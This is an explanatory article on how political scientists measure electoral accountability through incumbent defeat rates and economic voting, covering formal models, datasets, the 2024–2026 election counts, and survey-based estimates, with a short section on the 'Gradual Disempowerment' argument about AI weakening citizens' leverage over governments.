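# Incumbent defeat and economic voting as measures of electoral accountability

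## What it means for voters to hold a government to account

Electoral accountability is the extent to which voters can remove a government for what it has done, and to which governments act differently because they can be removed. Voters in a representative democracy cannot supervise a government from day to day and have no contract to enforce against it, but they can refuse to re-elect it. A government that wants to stay in office therefore has a reason to care how its record will look at the next election, and much of the case for elections depends on how strong that reason is.

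Political scientists judge the strength of electoral accountability mostly from three kinds of evidence. They measure the incumbent turnover rate, which is the share of elections after which the governing party or leader leaves office. They estimate the economic vote, which is how much a given change in the economy, or in voters' view of it, changes support for the incumbent. And they compare economic votes between places that differ in clarity of responsibility, which is how easily voters can tell which party controls policy. Whether a high value on any of these measures is good news about democracy depends on what has to happen for a bad outcome to lead to a better-behaved government.

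### From an outcome to a change in conduct

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, first published in 1999, Fearon (2012) defines one person as accountable to another if the first is obliged to act on the second's behalf and the second can punish or reward the first for the results. Elected politicians clearly meet this definition, which is broad enough to cover company boards too. Fearon treats separately the harder question of how far a given set of incentives leads politicians to do what voters would want.

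For the threat of removal to do any work, several things have to happen:

1. Something occurs that voters care about, say a rise in unemployment.
2. Voters notice it.
3. They attribute it to the government, and not to foreign markets or bad luck.
4. They vote on that belief.
5. Enough of them do so that the government loses office.
6. Governments, expecting all this, behave differently from the start.

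The change in conduct is last on the list because it depends on all the other items, though it happens before them. A minister who fears defeat in four years acts differently now, and if that change is large enough, the government may not be defeated, so a count of defeats would miss the effect.

Each measure covers part of this chain. Counting defeats shows whether governments lose office, but not why. Researchers who estimate the economic vote relate vote choice to either an economic outcome, such as official growth figures, or voters' perception of it, as reported in surveys. They have to infer whether voters hold the government responsible for that outcome. Studies of clarity of responsibility test this indirectly. If the economy affects votes more where one party plainly runs the government, then voters probably do care who is responsible. None of this work directly observes the change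 in a government's conduct, because that would require knowing what the same government would have done with no election ahead of it.

Maloy (2014), in *Linkages of Electoral Accountability*, criticizes the usual practice of relating the incumbent's electoral performance to economic indicators. Such studies treat a good economy as a proxy for contented voters and responsive government, but voters can be unhappy in good times, and the state of the economy may have little to do with anything the government did. Maloy adds that punishment and responsive policy can each exist without the other. Voters may remove politicians without policy changing, and politicians may serve voters well even though their careers do not depend on it. Sensible policies and satisfied citizens are therefore not enough to show that voters are in control.

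### Punishing poor effort, or choosing able people

Two main accounts explain why voters would judge a government by its past results. In the sanctioning account, they punish poor effort to deter it. In the selection account, they use the record to pick the more competent candidate. The difference matters for measurement because the accounts imply different patterns in voting data when voters hold a government to account well.

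Barro (1973), in *The Control of Politicians*, wrote an early formal version of sanctioning. Officials in the model gain privately from overpaying government suppliers, through campaign contributions or promises of a later job, so they want more public spending than the public does. Voters respond with a ceiling: they re-elect an official who keeps spending under it and dismiss one who does not. If they set the ceiling too low, the official will take everything on offer this term and leave. Their best choice is a ceiling just loose enough that complying and coming back beats grabbing and going. The private income they must then tolerate is

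Φ(1 − e^(−rT)) + (w − s)e^(−rT)

where Φ is the most the official could extract if unchecked, r the rate at which the official discounts the future, T the length of a term, w the wage outside politics and s the official salary. If the salary equals the outside wage, the second part vanishes. At a discount rate of 5 per cent and with four-year terms, the official keeps about 18 per cent of Φ; with eight-year terms, about 33 per cent. (The formula applies as long as voters would still like spending to be lower.) Barro concludes that electoral control is "only partially effective", and in a last term it disappears, since the official has nothing left to lose.

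In Barro's model, the threat of being voted out makes officials who can run again always comply with voters' demands, so they never lose. A count of incumbent defeats would therefore miss the accountability that this threat produces.

Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, added that voters cannot see what the government does, only a result equal to effort multiplied by luck. The incumbent learns how lucky the term will be before deciding how hard to work, and voters re-elect if the result reaches a standard K. With good luck, the incumbent can reach K with little effort and does just enough to get there. If luck is so bad that reaching K would take more effort than the office is worth, the incumbent does nothing and accepts defeat.

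Suppose, for example, that luck is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, that each unit of effort lowers the incumbent's payoff by one, and that keeping office is worth D, which is at most 1. Reaching the standard K takes effort of K divided by luck, so the incumbent makes the effort only if luck is at least K/D, which happens with probability 1 − K/D. The voters' average result is therefore K(1 − K/D), which is highest when K = D/2. At that standard, the incumbent makes the effort with probability one half, whatever the value of D.

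So half of all incumbents lose, however much they value office. But voters' average result per term is D/4, where D is the value of keeping office. If D rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the average result rises from 0.1 to 0.2, so voters have twice the influence even though the turnover rate is the same. Ferejohn proves more generally that, for a broad class of luck distributions, voters' welfare rises with the value of office but the removal rate, which is not always one half, does not depend on it.

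Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, a comment on the original article, show that Ferejohn was wrong to think a constant standard is best. Voters do better with standards that grow more lenient over time, because the prospect of easier standards later makes officials work harder early on. The figure of one half therefore applies to voters who use Ferejohn's constant standard, and there is no reason to expect it in real elections. The distinction between how often incumbents lose and how much voters gain is still useful.

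Ferejohn assumes that all candidates have the same abilities and preferences, so voters lose nothing by carrying out their threat to replace the incumbent. But if candidates differ even slightly, and voters believe that an incumbent who has just had a bad term is still better than the challenger, voters who look ahead will keep the incumbent. The incumbent knows this, so the threat no longer deters poor performance. This is the main problem with pure sanctioning, and it is why many theorists prefer the account Fearon contrasts with it, in which voters try to select good types.

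*Context and the Economic Vote* (Duch and Stevenson 2005) describes a selection model that builds on work by the economist Alberto Alesina and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal. In the model, unexpected growth comes partly from the government's competence, which persists, and partly from luck, which does not. Voters see only the total. They treat it as a signal of competence and give it less weight when luck causes more of the variation in growth.

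Both accounts predict an economic vote, so finding one does not decide between them. They part company over coalitions. On the sanctioning view, shared power weakens the economic vote because voters get confused about whom to blame, and better information should repair it. Duch and Stevenson argue that under selection the economic vote shrinks even if voters know perfectly well which party holds which job, since one year's growth reveals less about any single party when several had a hand in it. (Their printed hypothesis has economic evaluations becoming "more important" as parties share power, which contradicts the argument leading up to it; the argument is the thing to go by.)

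The accounts also differ over last terms. An official who worked only for fear of losing office should slacken once re-election is impossible, whereas one chosen for competence should stay competent. A selection theorist can read a low turnover rate as a sign that voters have found people worth keeping, while a sanctioning theorist might conclude that officials are behaving or that voters have stopped asking much of them. Both motives probably operate in the same electorate, which makes any single reading of the rate harder to defend.

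### Removing a government without controlling it

Leverage is the influence that the threat of removing a government gives voters over policy and its results. Voters can have the power to remove a government and still have no leverage, as in a case Ferejohn describes.

Suppose three voters each care only about the money that reaches their own district, and each promises to support the incumbent in return for 10 units. The incumbent needs two votes, so two districts get 10 and the third gets nothing. The third voter would have done better to ask for 9, but that would push one of the others out of the majority and give that voter a reason to ask for 8. The bidding continues until the voters ask for nothing, and the incumbent wins without doing any work. The voters could still remove the incumbent, but they know that a challenger who promised more would be just as tempted to do no work once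 in office.

In Ferejohn's model, voters can solve this problem by judging the government on the total for all voters instead of their own share, which gives them back all the control that a single voter would have. This gives some theoretical support to the practice in economic-voting research of asking people for a retrospective evaluation of the national economy (has it got better or worse over the past year?) and not only about their own finances. Ferejohn concedes that agreeing on a common measure is hard, because voters will prefer different ones and politicians will try to buy off groups one at a time.

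Set side by side, the model cases make a poor advertisement for turnover as a measure of leverage:

| Model case | Incumbents who lose | What voters get |
|---|---|---|
| Spending ceiling, official can run again | None | A partial brake on spending |
| Common standard, office worth 0.4 | Half | 0.1 a term |
| Common standard, office worth 0.8 | Half | 0.2 a term |
| Voters bid against one another | None | Nothing |

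These models are very simple, and they do not show how often real elections resemble the bottom row. They do show that the number of defeats alone is not enough to infer how much leverage voters have, whether defeats are common or rare.

In all four cases the government could have delivered more if it had tried, and where leverage failed, it was because nothing made the government try. Leverage can also fail when a government tries hard and the result does not change. Whether trying changes the result depends on the government's room to manoeuvre, meaning the range of policies that markets, treaties, creditors and firms leave open to it. If that range is narrow, voters could dismiss one government after another for a slump that none of them could have prevented, and both turnover and the economic vote would be high. How much changes when one party replaces another is an empirical question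 with its own literature.

### The claim that elections could outlast human influence

An argument about artificial intelligence has made the distinction more pressing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could gradually lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI systems come to do one task after another better or more cheaply than people do. This could happen without machines suddenly seizing power.

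In their view, elections are only part of what makes governments serve citizens, and perhaps the smaller part. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the police and army, which gives citizens influence that doesn't have to be written into a constitution. If AI systems come to produce most of the taxable income and do much of the administration and policing, that influence weakens. They see the nearest existing parallel in the rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and can be less attentive to its citizens because it does not depend on taxing them.

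This could happen while elections continue. Kulveit and colleagues write that democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful". Politicians would still make the decisions in name, but they would rely on AI systems for advice about which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is. Other AI systems would carry out the laws in ways too complex for an oversight board to follow. Meanwhile, crime might fall and public services might improve. Voters could still notice outcomes, credit or blame the government and vote accordingly, and governments could still lose office. The chain would break at its last link, because a change of politicians, or the fear of one, would no longer alter what the state does.

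Kulveit and colleagues present this argument as conditional. It needs AI to replace human labour very broadly, whereas earlier technologies replaced particular tasks. It also relies heavily on the parallel with rentier states, which does not fit an established democracy closely, because a state can stop needing its citizens' taxes and still have a government that needs their votes. They reply that such a state would lose less by rolling back civil liberties and the power of citizens. But that is a different danger from elections that continue and achieve little, and probably a more visible one.

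They also propose political indicators to track, including the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it, and the role of AI systems in legal processes, policy formation and security forces. One indicator bears directly on accountability, "the effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes". They don't explain how to calculate it, and they admit that many of the systems have no outside reference point to measure against. Turnover rates and economic voting are the obvious candidates, if only because the data already exist. Duch and Stevenson alone had 163 surveys from 18 countries. Those surveys record voters' opinions of the economy and their choice of party, but not what the government would have done if it had not been afraid of losing.

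## Counting how often incumbents are defeated

An incumbent turnover rate depends heavily on what researchers count as a defeat and which elections they include. In late 2024, journalists and political scientists published at least four counts of how governments had fared in recent elections. The share that did badly ranged from just over 70 per cent to 100 per cent, mostly because the counts used different definitions.

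### Whose defeat counts

Most researchers count defeats of parties rather than leaders, because the law requires many leaders to leave office. Mexican presidents serve a single term, so a count of leaders would show complete turnover in Mexico even if the same party won every election. Researchers who count parties then have to decide who represents the government when its leader isn't running.

Marx, Pons and Rollet (2025), in *National Elections Database*, apply unusually explicit rules for identifying the incumbent to 3,985 national elections between 1946 and 2018. In a presidential election, the incumbent is the sitting leader if he or she is running. Otherwise it is the candidate of the leader's party or, if the party has no candidate, whoever the government has clearly designated as its representative. To avoid counting caretakers as leaders, they define the leader as the person who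 held executive power for at least 365 days of the previous two years.

The order of these rules can determine whether an election counts as a defeat. In Indonesia in 2024, the outgoing president, Joko Widodo, backed Prabowo Subianto, from another party, against the candidate of Widodo's party, and Prabowo won. Under the rules of Marx and colleagues, this would be a defeat because the party's candidate takes precedence over the president's favourite. *Three Conclusions From the Global Year of Elections* (Carothers 2024) lists Indonesia among the countries where incumbents or their chosen successors won.

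Incumbent defeats are harder to count in parliamentary systems. Marx and colleagues treat the party that won the most seats at the previous election as the incumbent, and record a turnover if it doesn't come first again. This rule is easy to apply across many countries, but the largest party may not be in government. Sweden's Social Democrats in 2022 and Poland's Law and Justice in 2023 remained the largest parties but lost the premiership, while Spain's Socialists fell to second place in 2023 and kept it. The rule is therefore wrong about who lost office in all three elections.

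When a coalition governs, analysts also have to decide which parties' votes to count. Three parties governed Ireland before the election of November 2024. Vision of Humanity reports that the combined vote share of the two larger ones fell by only 0.4 points, to 42.7 per cent. The third, the Greens, fell from about 7 per cent to 3, so the whole coalition lost about four and a half points. Browne (2024), in *The year of governing precariously*, puts the coalition's loss at 1.9 points, which fits neither calculation. An analyst could defensibly report either that the government's vote share barely changed or that the government did fairly badly.

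Coalitions also change between elections. Norway's Labour and Centre parties formed a government in 2021, and Centre left it in January 2025. At the election that September, Labour's vote rose by nearly two points while Centre's fell by about eight. The government in office on polling day therefore gained votes, but the two parties that had governed for most of the term together lost about six points. Their combined loss is probably the better measure of accountability for the term, although Centre's voters may have been punishing it for leaving.

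### Losing votes, seats or office

A fall in vote share is the easiest loss to measure because it does not depend on the electoral system or on bargaining between parties after the vote. It also matters least to a government that stays in power. Pew Research Center's *Global Elections in 2024* distinguishes governments that lost power that year, such as those of Britain, Botswana, Ghana and Uruguay, from those that suffered setbacks but stayed in office. India's ruling party had to rely on coalition partners and South Africa's lost its majority for the first time since apartheid, but both still governed.

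Whether Taiwan's governing party won or lost the elections of January 2024 depends on which outcome an analyst records. The Democratic Progressive Party kept the presidency, though its share of the presidential vote fell by 17.1 points, according to Browne. In the legislative election on the same day, its vote share rose by 2.2 points, but it lost its majority.

It can also take months after an election to find out whether an incumbent has lost office. In Austria's September 2024 election, the far-right Freedom Party came first and the People's Party, which held the chancellorship, lost 11.2 percentage points. The People's Party kept the chancellorship after five months of negotiations.

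Where elections are rigged, an incumbent's survival in office may show nothing about what voters wanted. In an interview for Harvard International Review's *A Year of Elections*, the Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky cites Venezuela, where he says the opposition won by 30 points in 2024 and the government stole the election. A count based on who holds office would record this as an incumbent victory, so the total depends a good deal on which countries are included. Some elections, such as the 2026 American midterms, also leave the executive in place whatever the result.

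### What the datasets record

Many governments end without an election. The Comparative Political Data Set's *Codebook Government Composition 1960-2023* (2025) distinguishes seven reasons for a government's end: elections, the prime minister's voluntary resignation, resignation for health reasons, a coalition break-up, a lost confidence vote, intervention by the head of state and the entry of new parties into the coalition. These categories only partly separate voters' decisions from politicians' decisions, since a prime minister may resign voluntarily in response to bad polls.

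The best-known claim about 2024 is based on data from ParlGov, a database of parties, elections and cabinets. ParlGov covers EU countries and most other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, but it excludes the OECD's presidential systems, including the United States (ParlGov 2024). It records a new cabinet after any general election, change of prime minister or change in the parties with ministers, so a re-elected government counts as a new cabinet. ParlGov's *Project description* lists about 1,000 elections and 1,600 cabinets. Under the basic rule, each election starts at most one cabinet, so at least about 600 cabinets began in some other way. Using changes of cabinet to measure voters' verdicts would therefore count many coalition reshuffles.

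The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) has data on political institutions going back to 1789. Its turnover variables record whether an election changed the head of state or head of government, with a middle category for a new person from the same party, which is useful for cases like Mexico's. *Election-Year Democracy Indicators from V-Dem (1946–2024)*, a smaller table drawn from the project, records whether the head of government lost the election.

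The Archigos dataset, which Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza introduced in 2009, tracks individual leaders instead of elections. It records when each country's effective ruler took and left power, and whether the exit was regular, irregular (by a coup, for instance), imposed by a foreign state or due to death or ill health. This information is useful for studying coups and wars. But Archigos classifies both losing an election and reaching a term limit as regular exits, so researchers need to add election results to calculate an electoral defeat rate.

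Our World in Data's *Elections recently led to a change in government* (2026) presents the Lexical Index, which sensibly defines turnover as control of government passing to the opposition as the result of an election. The index gives each country a 1 if this has happened in the current year or any of the previous eleven. A country with one change of government in those twelve years gets the same score as a country with four, and a country can keep its 1 for more than a decade after changes stop.

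| Dataset | What it records | Problem for a turnover rate |
|---|---|---|
| ParlGov | Elections and cabinets in 37 democracies | New cabinets include re-elected governments |
| CPDS | Why each government ended | A resignation may anticipate a defeat |
| Marx and colleagues | Whether the incumbent party or candidate came first | The largest party may not govern |
| V-Dem | Whether an election changed the head of state or government | Office can survive a stolen election |
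| Archigos | How each leader entered and left power | Defeats and term limits share a code |
| Lexical Index | Any change of governing party in 12 years | It cannot show how often changes happen |

### Four counts of the 2024 losses

Shortly after the American election, John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* claimed that incumbents had lost ground in all ten major countries that ParlGov tracked and that had held national elections in 2024. This was the first time this had happened in almost 120 years of records, according to the passage quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Comparative Incumbencies*. By the end of December, the count had risen to twelve "developed western countries" in the version that Goddard (2024) quotes in *What the 'Year of Democracy' Taught Us*. The two additions are probably Ireland and Iceland, which had voted in between.

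ParlGov cannot have supplied all of this data. The version on ParlGov's *Data* (2023) dates from November 2023, before any of the 2024 elections, and the database omits the United States, whose Democrats appear in the newspaper's account. Burn-Murdoch must have added the new results to the historical series. That series is weaker in its early years than "120 years of records" suggests, since ParlGov describes its entries from before 1945 as experimental and possibly in need of revision. These problems don't make the finding wrong, but I would be more comfortable relying on "worst since the war" than on "worst in 120 years".

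The finding concerns vote share in a small group of mostly European countries. A government could lose vote share and stay in power, as Ireland's did. The finding also leaves out incumbents who did well elsewhere. Burton's exceptions, below, include Mexico, which has a presidential system, and Finland, whose 2024 election was for the presidency. ParlGov does not cover those elections.

*Democrats aren't alone* (Burton, 2024) reports a count by 538, a data-journalism site owned by ABC News, which found that the incumbent party lost seats or vote share in over 80 per cent of the democracies that had voted by mid-November. This is a generous definition of losing, since a fall in either is enough. The definition of a democracy is also generous, as it includes any country that scored at least 5 on the 0-to-10 Democracy Index, provided the opposition had not boycotted the election. Burton names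 Mexico, Finland, Moldova and the Dominican Republic as places where incumbents gained, but does not give the number of countries in the sample.

Of the three counts, only Levitsky's uses removal from office. Rising, Lawless and Riccardi (2024), in *Since the pandemic, incumbents have been ousted in 40 of 54 elections*, attribute the count directly to him and describe the 54 as elections in Western democracies. A month later he gave Harvard International Review an updated figure of 41 out of 55, which he rounded to "nearly 80 percent", though it is 74.5 percent. "Western" here includes eastern Europe and Latin America. Including Latin America matters because, as Carothers notes, incumbents lost every presidential election there from 2018 to 2023 except Paraguay's.

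Levitsky did not list the elections he counted in either interview, so his total is hard to check. It rose by only one between the interviews, although Uruguay, Ireland and Iceland, all in the regions he names, voted in that time. He may not have finished updating it, or he may exclude some small countries. The difference is unlikely to affect the overall pattern much, but such a widely repeated figure should come with a list of the elections it includes.

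A fourth count, in *Incumbents are losing around the world, not just the U.S* (Nguyen 2024), can be checked because it lists the countries. It covers the 25 largest economies, excluding Switzerland and those without free elections. The top office had changed hands since 2022 in 13 of the 18 countries listed, or 72 per cent. Two of the 13 are debatable: Indonesia, and France, where Emmanuel Macron won re-election as president in 2022 but his party lost the premiership in 2024. Not counting either as a change would lower the rate to 61 per cent.

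| Count | Elections included | What counts as losing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | 10, later 12, developed Western countries voting in 2024 | Lower vote share | All |
| Burton | Democracies voting in 2024, to mid-November | Fewer seats or lower vote share | Over 80% |
| Levitsky | Europe, the Americas, Australia and New Zealand since early 2020 | Removal from office | 40 of 54, later 41 of 55 |
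| Nguyen | 18 large economies since 2022 | Loss of the presidency or premiership | 13 of 18 |

Carothers disputes that 2024 was a uniquely terrible year for incumbents. He argues that they had been doing badly for some time and that a sizeable number won, including in El Salvador, Mongolia and Taiwan. His objection is strong against the claim that governments everywhere lost power, but weaker against the claim that they lost votes. Bluhm (2025) puts the average fall in incumbents' vote share in developed countries at about 7 per cent (presumably percentage points), more than double the average in any year during or after the Great Recession. The size of that fall seems to me better evidence of an unusual year than the fact that everyone's vote went down.

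### The elections of 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, Pew Research Center named six countries whose 2025 elections would show whether the anti-incumbent mood had lasted: Canada, Chile, Germany, Jamaica, Norway and Singapore. The sample is small but useful because Pew chose it before the results were known. Governing parties kept the top office in four of the six.

Canada's result was the most surprising. Browne noted that in December 2024 the Liberals had about half as much support as the Conservatives. Justin Trudeau then resigned, Mark Carney replaced him, and in April 2025 the Liberals won again, increasing their share of the vote from about 33 to 44 per cent. Singapore's People's Action Party and Norway's Labour Party also gained votes. Jamaica's Labour Party won a third term but lost more than a dozen seats.

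Germany's Social Democrats fell from 25.7 to 16.4 per cent of the vote and lost the chancellorship, then returned to government as the junior partner of the Christian Democrats, who had beaten them. This result is a defeat if researchers count leaders who lost office, but not if they count parties that left government. In Chile, President Gabriel Boric could not run for a second consecutive term, and his governing coalition's candidate lost heavily to José Antonio Kast.

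Australia was not on Pew's list. Browne had found little in the 2024 results to encourage its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, but in May 2025 his Labor Party increased its majority, winning 94 of 150 seats, up from 77. A forecast based on the anti-incumbent wave would have been badly wrong in both Australia and Canada.

Other governments lost. South Korea's conservatives lost the presidency in June 2025, after parliament and the constitutional court had removed Yoon Suk Yeol for imposing martial law. Czech voters brought back Andrej Babiš in October. This would not be a turnover under the largest-party rule, because his party had also narrowly won the most seats in the previous parliament, though it spent the term in opposition. In the Netherlands, Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom, the largest party in the old parliament, tied for first place with 26 seats. Marx and colleagues leave turnover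 undefined for such a result.

The record for 2026 is mixed as well. Japan's Liberal Democrats, who had lost their majority in 2024, won a large one in February under a new leader, Sanae Takaichi. In April Hungarian voters ended Viktor Orbán's sixteen years in power. Only a few dozen national elections are held each year, in very different countries, so it is hard to tell a change in the underlying rate of incumbent defeat from chance variation.

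### Long-run rates and the cost of ruling

For most of the history of elections, incumbents rarely lost. Adam Przeworski, a political scientist who has assembled records of national elections since 1788, finds that incumbents lost only about one in five. His count includes one-party elections, elections in which few people could vote, and elections that the government was not prepared to lose, so the gap between his figure and Levitsky's three in four doesn't show how much more demanding voters have become. The count is useful for studying how rare peaceful changes of power have been, but it is a poor baseline for judging a modern democracy.

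Vote share has a better baseline, the cost of ruling, which is the average loss of votes by governing parties whatever their performance. Nannestad and Paldam (2002), in *The Cost of Ruling*, put it at a little over two percentage points a term in established democracies, with surprisingly little difference between countries. One of several explanations they consider is that voters react more strongly to bad news than to equally good news, so even an average record loses votes. Another is that a party wins by promising things to several groups and disappoints some of them once it has to choose.

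A fall of 7 points is thus about three times the normal loss. The baseline also shows why losses by every incumbent are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose, for illustration, that changes in the incumbent's vote follow a bell curve with an average of −2.25 points and a standard deviation of 5. About two thirds of incumbents would then lose votes in an ordinary year. All of a group of ten would lose votes about 2 per cent of the time if the elections were independent, and more often if they shared a cause such as inflation, as the elections of 2024 very probably did.

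The cost of ruling also complicates the use of turnover as a measure of accountability. A party that loses two points of the vote every term will eventually lose office, even if voters ignore its record. We would therefore expect parties to alternate regularly in office whether voters judge governments by their records or just tire of them.

### When defeat is unrelated to performance

In the report by Rising and colleagues, Rob Ford, a political scientist at the University of Manchester, asked of the 2024 elections "what incentive is there for governments to try?" if voters throw out good and bad governments alike. The incentive depends on how much more likely a government is to lose after a bad term than after a good one. The turnover rate is an average of these two probabilities, so it cannot show the difference between them.

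In a country where half of all terms are bad and governments lose 75 per cent of elections, they might lose at that rate whatever their record, so that good government brings no electoral reward. Or they might lose every election after a bad term and half of those after a good one, so that a good record improves their chances of re-election by 50 percentage points. That is the largest reward possible at this turnover rate. If governments lost 50 per cent of elections instead, the reward could be anywhere from zero to 100 points. More defeats can therefore leave less room for accountability once the turnover rate exceeds the share of bad terms.

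Cheibub and Przeworski (1999), in *Democracy, Elections, and Accountability for Economic Outcomes*, studied heads of government around the world between 1950 and 1990 and asked whether those who presided over better economic results stayed in office longer. In democracies, economic performance made little difference to how long they stayed. This appears to undermine the idea that elections make governments answer for the economy.

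That finding doesn't rule out an effect of the economy on votes. The two authors also found that nearly half of the prime ministers who left office peacefully did so because of manoeuvres within their own party or coalition rather than electoral defeat. Many presidents leave because of term limits. An analysis of how long leaders survive mixes these exits with electoral defeats, which could hide a real effect on votes. An economic slump might also reduce a government's vote share by three points and still leave it in office.

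Exits between elections may also reflect some accountability to voters. Trudeau left office in 2025 largely because his colleagues expected to lose the next election under him. His party replaced him and then won, so a count of defeated parties would not record his departure.

A low turnover rate is ambiguous for a similar reason. In Barro's model of spending, officials who can run again never lose, because they do what voters require of them. The same party has governed Singapore since 1959. Good government could explain why it has not lost since, as its supporters would say, but so could rules that have made it very difficult to beat, as its critics would say.

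### Estimating the chance of defeat before the election

A government's behaviour during its term depends on how likely it thinks it is to lose, not on whether it later does. Kayser and Lindstädt (2015), in *A Cross-National Measure of Electoral Competitiveness*, try to estimate this risk as the probability that the largest party in parliament will lose that position at the next election. Their estimate takes into account how far ahead the party is, how much votes in the country tend to shift between elections, and how the electoral system turns votes into seats.

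A government's risk of defeat depends on how volatile the vote is as well as on the size of its lead, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a governing party is 6 points ahead of its main rival, the party with more votes gets more seats, and changes in the lead follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the standard deviation of those changes is 6 points, the party has a 16 per cent chance of falling behind. In a more volatile country, where the standard deviation is 12 points, the chance is 31 per cent. The government in the second country would have more reason to worry about defeat, even if both governments went on to win.

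This measure improves on counting defeats because it can detect pressure on a government that survives. It also lets researchers compare countries with different electoral systems, where the same lead in votes may mean very different things. But it has the same problem as in the Swedish case, since a party can remain the largest and still lose office. A high probability of defeat also doesn't show whether governing better would reduce it. A government facing Ford's indiscriminate voters would be in great danger of losing but would have no reason to govern better.

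To find that out, one needs to know how many votes a party loses for a bad record and how close the contest is. In the first example, a slump that cut the lead from 6 points to 3 would raise the chance of defeat from 16 to 31 per cent. If the party had started 20 points ahead, the economic vote from the same slump would be the same size, but the chance of defeat would rise only from 0.04 to 0.2 per cent, which is unlikely to worry a finance minister.

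## Estimating how strongly the economy moves votes

To find out how many votes a government loses for a bad record, researchers estimate how votes change when the record changes. Most of this work concerns the economy, because economic statistics go back a long way and pollsters in many countries have asked similar questions about the economy. Researchers use either election results and official statistics or voter surveys.

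### Election results and economic statistics

Researchers working with election results record the change in the incumbent's vote share at each election, along with the country's growth, unemployment and inflation over the year or so before the vote. They then use regression to find the weights on these economic figures that best fit the results. In an influential early study of American congressional elections, published in 1971, Gerald Kramer explained the vote for the president's party by that year's growth in real income per head, rise in consumer prices and change in unemployment.

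The result is an equation such as this one, with made-up numbers:

change in vote share = −3.25 + 0.8 × growth − 0.5 × rise in unemployment − 0.3 × inflation

If growth is 2 per cent, inflation is 2 per cent and unemployment is steady, the incumbent loses 2.25 points, which is about the normal cost of ruling. If the economy instead shrinks by 1 per cent and unemployment rises by 2 points, the incumbent loses 5.65 points. The economic vote for this slump is the difference, 3.4 points, since the government would have lost the rest anyway.

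A recession usually lowers growth and raises unemployment at the same time, so estimates of their separate effects are less reliable than estimates of their combined effect. The small number of elections is a bigger problem. The United States held only 18 presidential elections from 1952 to 2020. Suppose growth varies between elections with a standard deviation of 2 points, and everything else that affects the incumbent's vote has a standard deviation of 4. With 18 elections, the margin of error on the growth coefficient would be about one point either way. If the true value were 0.8, a researcher could get an estimate of zero or 1.6. Researchers can also choose between growth over the last two quarters, the last year or the whole term, and with so little data they can often find a measure that fits the results.

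Pooling many countries gives more elections to study, but fitting a single equation to them assumes that voters everywhere respond in the same way. Duch and Stevenson list contradictory results from such studies. Lewis-Beck and Mitchell found an economic vote in 27 elections, while Paldam found a very weak effect at best in 197. Powell and Whitten studied about 100 elections and found that the size of the effect depended on how clearly one party was responsible. Paldam's weak average could therefore combine countries where the economy affects votes a lot with countries where it hardly affects them.

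This method does have one large advantage, which is that official growth figures don't depend on which party a survey respondent likes.

### Individual votes and opinions of the economy

With surveys, researchers can study thousands of voters per election instead of one result. They compare the votes of people who are otherwise similar but disagree about whether the national economy has got better, stayed the same or got worse.

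Duch and Stevenson reviewed over 300 surveys and kept 163 in which the questions were similar enough to compare. Their main procedure has five steps:

1. For each survey, fit a logit model, which is a regression for yes-or-no outcomes. The outcome is whether the respondent supports the party of the chief executive (the prime minister or president). The explanatory variables are the respondent's view of the economy and controls such as religion, class, partisanship and position on the left-right scale.
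2. Use the model to predict each respondent's probability of supporting that party.
3. Make each respondent's view of the economy one category worse, leave everything else alone and predict the probability again. Respondents who already gave the worst answer stay where they are.
4. Average the change over all respondents. This average is the economic vote in that survey.
5. Use these averages as the data for a second regression, which relates the size of the economic vote to features of the country and its government. This regression uses 152 of the averages and leaves out American congressional elections.

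A logit model works with the logarithm of the odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of supporting the governing party. Suppose a respondent has a 40 per cent probability of supporting it, and the coefficient is −0.22 for each category by which their view of the economy worsens. The log odds at 40 per cent are log(0.4/0.6), or −0.405. If the respondent's view worsens by one category, the log odds fall to −0.625, a probability of 34.9 per cent. The economic vote for this respondent is therefore about −5 percentage points.

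The same coefficient changes the probability less for people who have nearly made up their minds. A respondent with a 10 per cent probability would fall only to 8.2 per cent, and one at 90 per cent only to 87.8 per cent. It therefore makes sense to calculate the change for every respondent and then average the results, instead of calculating it once for a typical voter.

In the second stage, the simplest equation is

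EV = a + bC + error

where EV is a survey's economic vote and C is some feature of the political context, such as how far parties share power. Two complications affect how certain researchers can be about b. Each EV is itself an estimate, with its own margin of error. And the same party often governs during several surveys, so those surveys are not independent pieces of evidence. Duch and Stevenson adjust their standard errors for both.

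### The size of the economic vote

Across the 163 surveys, which cover 18 countries from 1979 to 2001, the economic vote averaged about −5 points and ranged from −15 to +8. About 80 per cent of the estimates were negative. Duch and Stevenson found the largest effects in Britain, Ireland, New Zealand, Spain and American presidential elections. In Italy, Belgium and American congressional elections there was almost none. (They also put the British figure for much of the 1980s near −20, which is outside their own range, so the extremes are approximate.)

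The contrast between American presidential and congressional elections is useful because the same voters face the same economy in both. They hold the president's party responsible for the economy when they choose a president, but hardly at all when they choose a member of Congress. So a small economic vote needn't mean that voters don't care about the economy.

The economic vote also changed a lot within countries. Britain's was only about −5 in the 1990s, and Belgium's was large in the late 1980s but close to zero before and after. Constitutions changed much less, so they can't explain these swings. In *The Economic Vote*, Duch and Stevenson (2008) extended the work to 165 studies in 19 countries and again found that the effect varied a good deal with the political context.

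An average of −5 means that the government would be predicted to lose 5 points if everyone who could rate the economy one category lower did so. An actual recession may change fewer minds. If a mild slump lowered the ratings of only a third of these people, the loss would be nearer 2 points. The average also depends on how many people can still lower their rating. If half of respondents already say that the economy has got worse, they cannot go any lower, so the average shrinks even if opinions matter as much as ever to the others. Comparisons between a boom and a slump therefore need some care.

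Duch and Stevenson also calculated the effect of improving each respondent's view of the economy by one category, and found gains of the same size as the losses. Their pooled model, which combines 146 of the surveys, gives a similar result. A voter of average ideology who thinks the economy has stayed the same has a 28.5 per cent probability of supporting the chief executive's party when that party is not on the left. Thinking the economy has got worse lowers this probability by 10 points, and thinking it has got better raises it by 9.4. This is some evidence against the idea that governments lose votes each term because voters punish bad news more than they reward good news.

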